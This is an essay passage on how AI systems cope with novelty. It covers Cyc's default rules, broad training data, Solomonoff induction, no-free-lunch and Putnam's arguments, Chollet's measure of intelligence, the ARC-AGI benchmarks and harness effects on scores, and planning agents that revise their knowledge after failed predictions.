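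Lenat also divided the database into contexts, each with its own assumptions, so that "you can see people's noses" would not apply in the dark. One context he describes assumes that the people involved are healthy, sane, sighted and not babies, that the light is adequate, "and so on". The "and so on" leaves the list of conditions incomplete, which is the qualification problem again. Lenat and Marcus accept that even a single car accident has endless details, most of which will never be stated.

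Default rules make it possible to act without a complete list, and people seem to act much the same way. But these rules don't help a machine notice an exception that nobody has described. With the rule "open doors are passable by default", the robot will drive at the revolving door whenever its sensor returns "open", since nothing in its database marks the door as abnormal. An engineer can add the exception after a collision. The qualification problem therefore arises even for familiar actions and doesn't require anything as new as the first swim bladder.

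### Knowledge from very broad data

Developers of large language models train a network on a large part of the text people have put on the internet, adjusting its parameters until it predicts that text well, so they don't have to enter facts such as "barns have roofs" themselves. They hope that, with broad enough training, most situations that would surprise a narrower system will be familiar.

A simple statistical argument supports this view. Suppose one door in a thousand is a revolving door. A robot that has been through 10,000 randomly chosen doors has less than a 0.01% chance of never having encountered one. If a kind of door turns up only once in a million, the same robot has a 99% chance of never having encountered it, but for a fleet that shares records of ten million doors, the chance is less than 0.01%. Broad data can therefore give a system prior experience of rare cases.

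The argument gets much stronger if a system can learn the parts of situations separately. With 100 kinds of door, 100 kinds of floor and 100 kinds of crowd, a system that learns each combination as a whole needs a million lessons, while one that learns each part needs only 300. This reduction depends on the parts not interacting much. A wet floor is more dangerous on a ramp than in a corridor, so knowing about wet floors and about ramps may not be enough, just as knowing the operators was not enough for the transformers that Voigt and colleagues tested. How often trained systems manage such combinations has to be measured.

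Some things are new to everyone, so no training data can include them. But even these usually resemble something older. Someone who had read everything in print in 1850 would have known about turnstiles, water wheels and draughts, but not the modern revolving door. They could probably have worked out how to use one on first seeing it. This argument is the Breadth Hypothesis again, with reading in place of hand-written rules.

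Lenat and Marcus object that text, in particular, leaves out much of what everybody knows, because people rarely write it down. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly. It also contradicted itself about *Romeo and Juliet*, writing that Romeo kills himself at the end and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

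Those mistakes are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. The objection about unwritten knowledge holds up better, but it is weakened by how much a text implies without stating. Plenty of people have written about cats that drowned, choked or snored, and a system that predicts such stories well has a good deal of information about cats and breathing, even if nobody ever stated the fact. Knowledge that people hardly ever put into words, such as how hard to push a door that sticks, may be harder to recover. Images, video and recordings of robots at work could supply some of it.

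The AI researcher François Chollet replies more generally that competence gained from huge amounts of data is little evidence of how a system will do in situations the data doesn't cover. Defenders of the view can answer that such situations will become increasingly rare. The limiting case of that answer would be a system that includes every computable hypothesis.

### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

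In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that comes close to this. The task is to predict the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The task is broad, because a camera image, a text or a record of the office doors can all be written as such a sequence. Sterkenburg (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Solomonoff Induction* and criticises what the method's advocates have claimed for it.

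A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to every finite sequence. Hypothesis number i gives the sequence x the probability μ_i(x). The hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate these probabilities. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the computable hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Each then gets a prior weight w(i) greater than zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. For example, they could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities:

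ξ(x) = w(1)μ_1(x) + w(2)μ_2(x) + w(3)μ_3(x) + …

The mixture's probability for the next item is its probability for the sequence with that item added, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule, because hypotheses that predicted well gain weight relative to the others.

A mixture of three hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose the robot records each morning whether door 4 is open (1) or shut (0). Under hypothesis A, with weight 1/4, the door is always open. Under hypothesis B, also with weight 1/4, it alternates, starting with open. Under hypothesis C, with weight 1/2, each morning is the toss of a fair coin. The probability of three open mornings is 1 under A, 0 under B and 1/8 under C, so under the mixture it is 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 = 10/32. For four open mornings the sum is 1/4 + 0 + 1/32 = 9/32. After three open mornings, the mixture's probability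 that the door will be open on the fourth is therefore (9/32)/(10/32) = 9/10.

One can measure how well a predictor does by its loss on each item, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. It is zero if the predictor gave the outcome a probability of 1, and one bit if it gave a probability of 1/2. Since the probabilities of successive items multiply, their logarithms add, so the total loss on a sequence x is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole of x.

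Now compare the mixture with any one of its hypotheses. The sum ξ(x) contains the term w(i)μ_i(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μ_i(x). The mixture's excess loss over hypothesis i is therefore

−log ξ(x) + log μ_i(x) = −log [ξ(x)/μ_i(x)] ≤ −log w(i)

This holds for every sequence, however long. If the door is always open, hypothesis A loses nothing, and the three-part mixture has lost log(32/9), or about 1.83 bits, after four mornings. Since A has a weight of 1/4, the mixture's loss will never exceed 2 bits.

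A predictor that gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−100 loses at most 100 bits more than the true hypothesis over all time, as much as it would lose by guessing at random 100 times. Solomonoff gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, very roughly 2^−n for a program of n bits. A program that fills a page might be 16,000 bits long. A robot that made one prediction per second could lose that many bits by guessing at random for about four and a half hours, and after that it could lose no more relative to the true hypothesis.

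If the world is computable, this hypothesis space covers every situation. It contains programs that simulate revolving doors and swim bladders, and programs for things that nobody has invented yet. Unlike Borges's library, the mixture also provides a way to find the right program, because evidence shifts weight to the hypotheses that predict well.

Even when its assumptions hold, the bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. A program for "open for 1,000 mornings, then shut for good" is short, but the mixture will still assign a low probability to "shut" on morning 1,001. The loss also measures error in the predicted probabilities rather than the resulting damage, so a limit on the total does not protect a robot that the first large error destroys.

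It is also unclear whether the world is computable. Sterkenburg notes, however, that the bound can be read without assuming a computable world. Whatever produces the sequence, the mixture will do almost as well as any computable predictor. If every prediction method that people can use is computable, the mixture succeeds whenever any usable method does.

### No free lunch

Every hypothesis in the mixture has a weight, and these weights are assumptions. A small example shows why a learner needs some assumptions. Doors 1, 2 and 3 can each be open or shut, which gives eight arrangements. For each arrangement, the robot must learn whether the east corridor is the faster route. It has tried six arrangements and has to guess the answers for the other two. The table gives the number of correct guesses two learners make for each of the four possible pairs of answers.

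| True answers for the two untried arrangements | Learner that guesses yes, yes | Learner that guesses yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, both learners get half the unknown answers right on average. So does every other learner, however it uses the six known answers, because each unknown answer is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the other answers are. David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this in the 1990s, known as no-free-lunch theorems.

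Suppose the robot's designer tells it that the answer is either always the same or depends on just one of the three doors. That leaves eight possible rules: always yes, always no, and two for each door. Any two of these rules disagree on at least four of the eight arrangements, and so on at least two of the six that the robot has tried. Only one rule can therefore fit all six, and if the designer is right, the robot will get both untried arrangements right. But if the east corridor follows door 1 in the six tried arrangements and does the opposite in the other two, the robot will get both wrong, with no earlier sign that the designer was mistaken.

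The theorem concerns an average over all possible labellings, most of which are patternless. Treating them all as equally likely assumes that the past carries no information about unseen cases, as the second designer's prior did for the doors in the office building. Nobody who uses a learning system believes this about the world, so the theorem doesn't show that no learner is better than any other, though it is sometimes read that way. It does imply, as Sterkenburg puts it, that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Broad training data can replace many assumptions about particular things, but the learner still needs some way to generalize from the cases it has seen to the ones it hasn't.

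Solomonoff's mixture seems to be an exception to this, since it eventually learns any computable pattern. It initially favours short programs, but enough evidence will overcome that preference. It has a different problem.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to construct a logic of induction that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such method could be fully general. He wanted a method that would eventually detect every computable pattern and that was itself computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

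For any computable predictor, the proof builds a sequence that defeats it, using a construction related to Cantor's. If the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5 that the first item is a 1, the first item is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Each later item follows the same rule, with the predictor given all the items before it. The predictor never gives the actual item a probability above 0.5, so it loses at least one bit at every step. The sequence is still computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and applying the rule. A second predictor that contains this program would get every item right.

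The sequence can look simple. The three-part mixture for door 4 starts by giving "open" a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the first item is 0. That rules out hypotheses A and B and leaves only the coin, which gives a probability of 0.5 every time. By Putnam's rule, every later item is then 1. The door is shut on the first morning and open every morning after that, but the mixture keeps losing one bit a day because it contains no hypothesis that predicts this pattern. One can add the missing hypothesis, but there will be another sequence that the enlarged mixture predicts badly.

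Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines whether there is any way round Putnam's argument. Carnap replied that a method need not detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a sequence in which exactly the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam thought this too narrow, because scientists could discover the prime-number law if it were true, and a general method should be able to as well.

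Putnam preferred a method that tests proposed theories in order and uses the first that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, the method will eventually settle on it. But Sterkenburg argues that this method is in the same position as Carnap's. If a program generates the proposals, Putnam's proof applies to the whole system. If people propose them, the method does not explain how they come up with the right one, which is what matters when a situation lies outside everything proposed so far.

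### Solomonoff and Levin's escape

The mixture of all computable hypotheses detects every computable pattern, so Putnam's proof implies that it cannot be computable. This is because no program can list exactly those hypotheses whose programs always give an answer. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them in advance.

Solomonoff, and later the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who made the idea rigorous, got round this by including programs that might never finish. A list of programs that each turn one whole number into another shows why this helps. If all of them always finish, one can define a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1 to the result. The new program differs from every program on the list, so the list was incomplete. But if the nth program never finishes when given n, the new program doesn't either, so it could already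 be on the list without contradiction.

The same device works for hypotheses about sequences. Some programs in the enlarged collection stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to the next item being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. But a computer can list all the programs and approximate the probability that their mixture gives to any sequence, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. The mixture also belongs to the collection it mixes. At first, the mixture seems to meet both of Putnam's conditions, if "a computer can approximate it from below" can replace "computable".

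Sterkenburg found that being able to approximate probabilities from below is not enough, because a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. If the estimates for the longer and the shorter sequence are 0.3 and 0.4, the prediction is 0.75. If the second estimate later rises to 0.6, the prediction falls to 0.5. The ratio can therefore move either way even though both estimates can only rise. The predictions eventually converge, but the user can never tell how far off they still are. Another diagonal argument rules out treating the predictions themselves as approximable from below. One feeds the predictor 1s until its estimate for another 1 passes 0.5, inserts a 0, and starts again. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictions never settle.

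More powerful machines would not help. If a machine could tell which programs finish, one could define a broader class of predictors for it, but Putnam's argument would apply to that class too, and so on at every higher level. Sterkenburg concluded in 2018, and again in 2026, that Putnam was right and that there can be no universal learning machine.

### Are approximations good enough?

Defenders of the approach can reply that Putnam's sequence is constructed to contradict the forecasts of one particular predictor, and that the weather or the caretaker is unlikely to produce it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the proof shows that learning systems must fail in practice. It applies less well where people have a reason to study the system. Spammers adapt to spam filters, and a parcel thief could learn what the robot expects. The example of the door that was shut once and then always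 open shows that a predictor can also fail without an adversary if it leaves out a simple possibility.

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could compute his method and suggested using it as a gold standard. Programmers can approximate it by limiting the length of the programs and the number of steps each may run, and then raising the limits as computers improve. On this view, progress in machine learning means getting closer to that standard by using more computing power and data.

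Sterkenburg objects that the ideal gives almost no guidance. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are infinitely many versions of Solomonoff's mixture. A hypothesis with weight 2^−100 in one might have weight 2^−1,000,000 in another, which would change the guarantee from 100 bits to 1,000,000. With a suitable choice of language and limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation. Because every approximation is computable, none keeps the one property that made the ideal attractive, its ability to learn every computable pattern. He thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether the mathematics was needed to reach it.

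He is similarly cautious about a link between the ideal and trained networks. In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly set parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which might help to explain why networks generalise so well. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but as the discovery of one particular inductive bias. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

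His criticism seems right about the ideal, but the advice to include many hypotheses is better than he makes it sound. The bound of −log w(i) also holds for mixtures that a computer can run. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors will never do worse than the best of them by more than 20 bits, and doubling the number of predictors adds only one bit to that bound. A broad mixture therefore loses very little accuracy, although it can need a great deal of computing time, as Cyc's theorem prover did. This is a strong argument for giving a system as much knowledge as it can use, if its surprises are mostly rearrangements of things somebody has met before. However, the guarantee is only relative to the predictors in the mixture. If all million treat every door as either open or shut, the mixture will still be nearly as good as the best of them, but none of them can handle the revolving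 door.

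## The view that the ability to learn matters more than stored knowledge

A robot that had practised on a million revolving doors would be very good at using them, but nobody could tell from this how it would cope with a paternoster, an old type of lift with open cabins that never stop moving. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that AI researchers had overlooked this problem. They kept comparing machines with people at board games and video games, although a developer can get a machine to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. The paper proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and how much practice it had.

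### Chollet's formula

For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

"Priors" here means everything useful that a system has built in, not only the weights it gives to possibilities. Chollet defines generalisation difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose the shortest program for getting a robot through any revolving door is 1,000 bits long, but the robot has practised only on slow doors. If turning the shortest program for slow doors into the one for all doors takes another 600 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If the robot's initial state already contained 200 of the 1,000 bits, its priors are 0.2, and if practice supplied 300 bits, its experience is 0.3. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the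 robot a score of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. A second robot that reaches the same skill from the same practice, but with priors of 0.7, scores only 0.6.

The full formula weights each task by how much it matters, then averages over the tasks and over the courses of training that lead to the required skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed at which a system acquires a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

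Nobody can calculate the original version exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The program's length also depends on the programming language, which was one of Sterkenburg's objections to Solomonoff's mixture. In practice, the formula is a guide to designing tests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

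The second robot gets through revolving doors just as well as the first, despite its lower score. The score matters to an employer only if the robot will later have to learn something else, such as how to use the paternoster lift.

### New to the developers

Chollet distinguishes several levels of generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right reply to every position doesn't need to generalise. Local generalisation, which he also calls robustness, means handling new cases from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he thought only living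 things had achieved it.

For the delivery robot, a new arrangement of ordinary doors requires only local generalisation. The paternoster seems to require at least broad generalisation, but that depends on what the developers knew. An engineer who knew about the paternoster could write a routine for it, and the robot would board successfully the first time, but the engineer would have done the generalising. Chollet therefore wants tests to be new to a system's developers as well as to the system. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation he co-founded, includes this requirement in its account of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

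If the engineer's routine works, the employer won't care who did the generalising. It will matter when the building changes again and the engineer has moved to another job.

### What a learner has to start with

Chollet wants systems to start with a small set of very general assumptions. He does not claim that they can learn from nothing, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out. He takes the assumptions from psychologists' work on the "core knowledge" that people appear to have from birth or early infancy. *ARC-AGI-2* lists the main ones, which concern objects (they continue to exist and stay in one piece), goals (some things act in pursuit of them), counting small numbers of things, and basic spatial relations such as symmetry and connection.

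A robot with these assumptions would treat a paternoster cabin as still existing after it disappears above the ceiling. It could count the seconds between cabins and recognise that a person standing in front of the shaft probably intends to board. But it would not know the word "paternoster", or that green lamps usually mean "go".

These assumptions are also an inductive bias, and they suit some situations better than others. A learner that expects solid, persistent objects will probably learn faster about doors than about smoke. Chollet chose these assumptions partly for fairness, since a test that relies only on what nearly everybody already knows gives neither people nor machines an advantage in knowledge.

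### Learning while in use

Most machine learning happens before anyone uses the system. Coping with a paternoster requires learning on the spot, and researchers have tried several ways to make systems do this.

In in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples into the input, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that models often do this by matching a new question to the most similar example, which works badly on unfamiliar tasks. The group wanted the model to work out a general rule first, but simply asking for one lowered the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model from 53.3% to 38.3% on task types held out from training.

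The researchers then trained the model to write better rules across many tasks. The model received three examples, but not the question, and wrote a rule and a procedure. A second copy of the model, which was not trained further, applied them to the question, and the rule-writer's reward depended largely on whether the answer was right. Training raised accuracy on the held-out types to 63.0%. The rules also changed much less when the researchers removed one of the three examples, so the model was probably relying less on any single example. However, another model gained only four percentage points, and the held-out tasks came from the same large collection as the training tasks.

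A second method, test-time training, does change the parameters. A robot might record its first few attempts at the paternoster, add mirror-image copies, and run some training steps on them before trying again. The programmer Mithil Vakde took this to an extreme in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trained a small network from scratch on a set of puzzles that included the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network solved 44% of the test puzzles.

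Neither method ensures that a system will look for the information it needs. A robot that only watches the paternoster may never find out whether its wheels can clear the gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to encourage experiments, because a failed attempt earns no reward even if it produces useful information.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAMER, a method that changes the reward to encourage exploration. A language model gets up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting position. After each failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which becomes part of its input for the next attempt. Rewards from later attempts also count towards earlier ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further back. If a success is worth 1 and comes only on the third attempt, the first attempt gets credit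 for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This encourages the model to gather information early, though immediate success still earns a higher reward. By training this way on many tasks, the model can learn a general way of exploring.

The group tested generalisation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained a model to fetch, examine, clean and heat objects, then tested it on two types of chore left out of training. On chores that required cooling an object, LAMER succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.8% for the same model without training. On chores that required fetching two objects, the figures were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%.

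The held-out chores were not very new. Cooling a potato in a fridge is much like heating it in a microwave, and fetching two objects means repeating the steps for fetching one. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the method carries over to harder tasks of the same kind or to fairly similar domains.

Exploration can also make success on the first attempt less likely. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, LAMER won 44.1% of the time on its first attempt, while the best ordinary method won 52.0%. Within three attempts, LAMER won 74.4% of the time and the ordinary method 55.1%. Exploring is therefore worthwhile if the system can start again, which a robot that falls down a paternoster shaft cannot do.

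### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to make shapes fall as if under gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

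According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training raised the competition record to 53.5%. Language models that simply continued text did badly throughout, but models that reason at length before answering did much better. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached nearly 76% with limited computing power. With much more, it exceeded 85%, which Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* cites as the human benchmark.

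ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same kind of grid, but the rules interact or apply in several steps, and a puzzle takes people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. The foundation tested more than 400 people. As the conference organiser AI Engineer points out, they could solve every puzzle between them, but not every participant could solve all of them. The language models eWeek listed scored between 0.0% and 1.3% at the launch. The best entry in the 2025 competition used test-time training and large numbers of artificially generated puzzles, and reached 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

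A program can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that one such program solved 13.33% of the public puzzles by searching for short rules, guided by hand-written versions of the core assumptions. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

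### Games without instructions

In the grid puzzles, the examples contain all the information and the task is always the same. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, instead tests whether a system can find out what to do. It consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

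The designers avoided letters, digits and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. They also ran automated players that pressed keys at random, and aimed for levels that these players would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. The 25 public games are for demonstration. Another 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made them harder and different in kind from the public ones.

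Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If the typical person who completed a level took 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it reaches 50 actions, the test stops. Later levels count for more. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier preview with six games, which ranked entries first by levels completed and allowed tens of thousands of actions. Long searches could do well under those rules, but the new scoring heavily penalises them.

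OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% by this measure. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising because many testers did not finish every game.

The best model scored 0.50% at release. The next table gives later results on ARC Prize's official test. All but the last result used what the foundation now calls the Standard harness. A harness is the software that sends a model each frame of the game, passes the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use.

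| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games.

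### Memory or strategy?

The same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so the software around a model affects its score. In July, OpenAI had found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Once OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

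ARC Prize then began to report both conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, and works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its maker's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the change of harness. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain may have come from keeping a better record of earlier play.

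A harness can also contain strategies that people worked out for particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

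The Provider Adapter seems different, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products and they contain nothing about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. So it seems fair to count the adapter as part of the system, as long as nobody compares the result with scores from the other harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is harder to judge. In it, a software team reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. If the team used the public games, the score would be weak evidence, because ARC Prize has published a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

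### How new were the games?

Keeping games private stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation sent it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

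A system can do well on a test because its designers prepared it for the format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) described a network with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, roughly o3's score in its cheaper mode, but only about 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The company designed the network around the structure of the puzzles' grids, so people had done much of the generalising.

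By the time OpenAI released Astra, the format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public for more than five months, and OpenAI had published an analysis of it. The company therefore knew what kind of game to expect, though the individual games may still have been new to it. This does not meet Chollet's requirement that a test be new to the developers. There is also a small risk that some games leaked, because ARC Prize has to send them to outside companies' servers to test those companies' models.

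Even so, preparation probably does not explain the whole result. Someone who has played a hundred puzzle games still has to find out how the next one works. Astra did this in fewer actions than most people, and wrote notes in its own shorthand to keep track of objects, rules and plans. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game and added new parts when it encountered fighting and moving guards. Astra seems to have adapted to each game, perhaps with much help from practice on similar ones.

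Scores on each new version of the test have started near zero, partly because the designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, and so leave out formats that current models already handle. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that models learn a format more than they learn to learn. Scores on a new format that nobody had picked for its difficulty would be more informative.

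The results also bear on Roli and colleagues' claim that an algorithm can rely only on luck when none of the steps to a solution looks like progress. ARC-AGI-3 levels are designed so that luck almost never works, and nobody tells the model what counts as winning. Astra won anyway, so a computational system can find an unstated goal and a route to it, at least in a small world. But every game has fixed rules, fixed keys and an ending that a designer chose, whereas the robot might need a movement it has never made before to board a paternoster. ARC Prize accepts that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation.

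Astra is also difficult to use as evidence that learning matters more than knowledge, because ARC Prize's test cannot show how much of the model's ability to learn depends on what it already knew. The test's score counts only the actions a model takes in a game. Chollet's formula would also count the relevant knowledge and practice the model had beforehand, which could be a great deal for a large language model. The test is still a reasonable way to compare how people and machines perform when they first encounter a game, since people also bring years of experience to it.

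*ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models work well only where their training has covered the subject and they can get exact feedback on their answers. If that is right, these models can learn partly because they have broad knowledge, as Lenat expected of Cyc when he planned for it to learn by reading. The small networks trained only on ARC data learned new rules with hardly any general knowledge, but only for puzzles of one kind.

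## The view that systems should detect surprises and adapt

A robot that can learn to use a paternoster still has to detect that there is something to learn. If its software classifies the open shaft as an ordinary doorway, it will drive in. A fourth group of researchers, many of them in robotics and automated planning, assumes that such mistakes will happen however much a system knows and however quickly it learns. They therefore build systems that check whether events match their predictions, work out what has changed when they don't, and revise their knowledge in the middle of a job.

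### Ashby's law

The idea has roots in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which limits how well any controller can protect a system from disturbances. Suppose 12 different things can go wrong on the delivery robot's route, and the robot has three possible responses. Suppose also that, for any one response, each of the 12 problems leads to a different outcome. Each response can then produce a given outcome, such as a delivered parcel, for at most one problem, so the robot can deliver the parcel in at most three of the 12 cases. Whatever it does, the 12 problems will lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least 12 responses. In logarithms, the law is

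log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

The requirement is weaker if one response deals with several disturbances, as stopping and waiting often does. The law also does not specify where the responses come from. A designer who can list the disturbances can supply a response to each, but if Kauffman and his colleagues are right that nobody can complete the list, the system will have to produce some responses itself.

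Ashby's 1948 homeostat, a machine with four connected electrical units, already did this in a simple way. Each unit had a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, its unit switched at random among 25 settings until the needles settled. The machine could recover even after somebody reversed one of its connections, although it had no representation of what had happened. But four units had 25^4 = 390,625 combinations of settings, and ten would have had almost 10^14, so random switching quickly becomes impractical as units are added. More recent systems use the details of a failure to decide what to try first.

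### From a failed prediction to a new plan

Much of the recent research uses a task that resembles the video game Minecraft. A program, usually called an agent, has to make a pogo stick. It breaks trees into logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, makes a tree tap, uses the tap to get rubber from a tree, and assembles everything at a crafting table. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe an agent that starts with enough knowledge to predict the result of everything it can do, before the researchers change the simulated world.

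The agent's knowledge includes a description of each action, with preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that should hold afterwards. For example, collecting rubber requires a tap next to a tree, and afterwards the agent should have rubber. A planning program chains these actions into a sequence that leads to the pogo stick. After each step, the agent compares the state of the world with the predicted state.

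If what the agent observes differs from what it expected, it treats its knowledge as wrong or incomplete, and the type of failure suggests how to respond. When no plan exists, perhaps because the crafting table has disappeared, the agent explores other rooms, opens the safe or approaches other characters. If a thief has taken the logs it was about to use, it only has to correct its record and plan again. If an action has unexpected effects, it rewrites the description of that action.

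An action that has no effect is harder to deal with. Suppose trees no longer break unless the agent is holding a tool. The agent first looks for a plan that avoids breaking trees, then tries the action again in case the failure was a fluke, and then looks for a missing precondition. Since it already needs a tool to break other materials, it adds "holding a tool" to the action's description, picks one up and hits the tree again. If the tree breaks, the new description replaces the old one and the planner continues. Otherwise, the agent tries related actions, and as a last resort it uses reinforcement learning to find a sequence of movements that has the desired effect.

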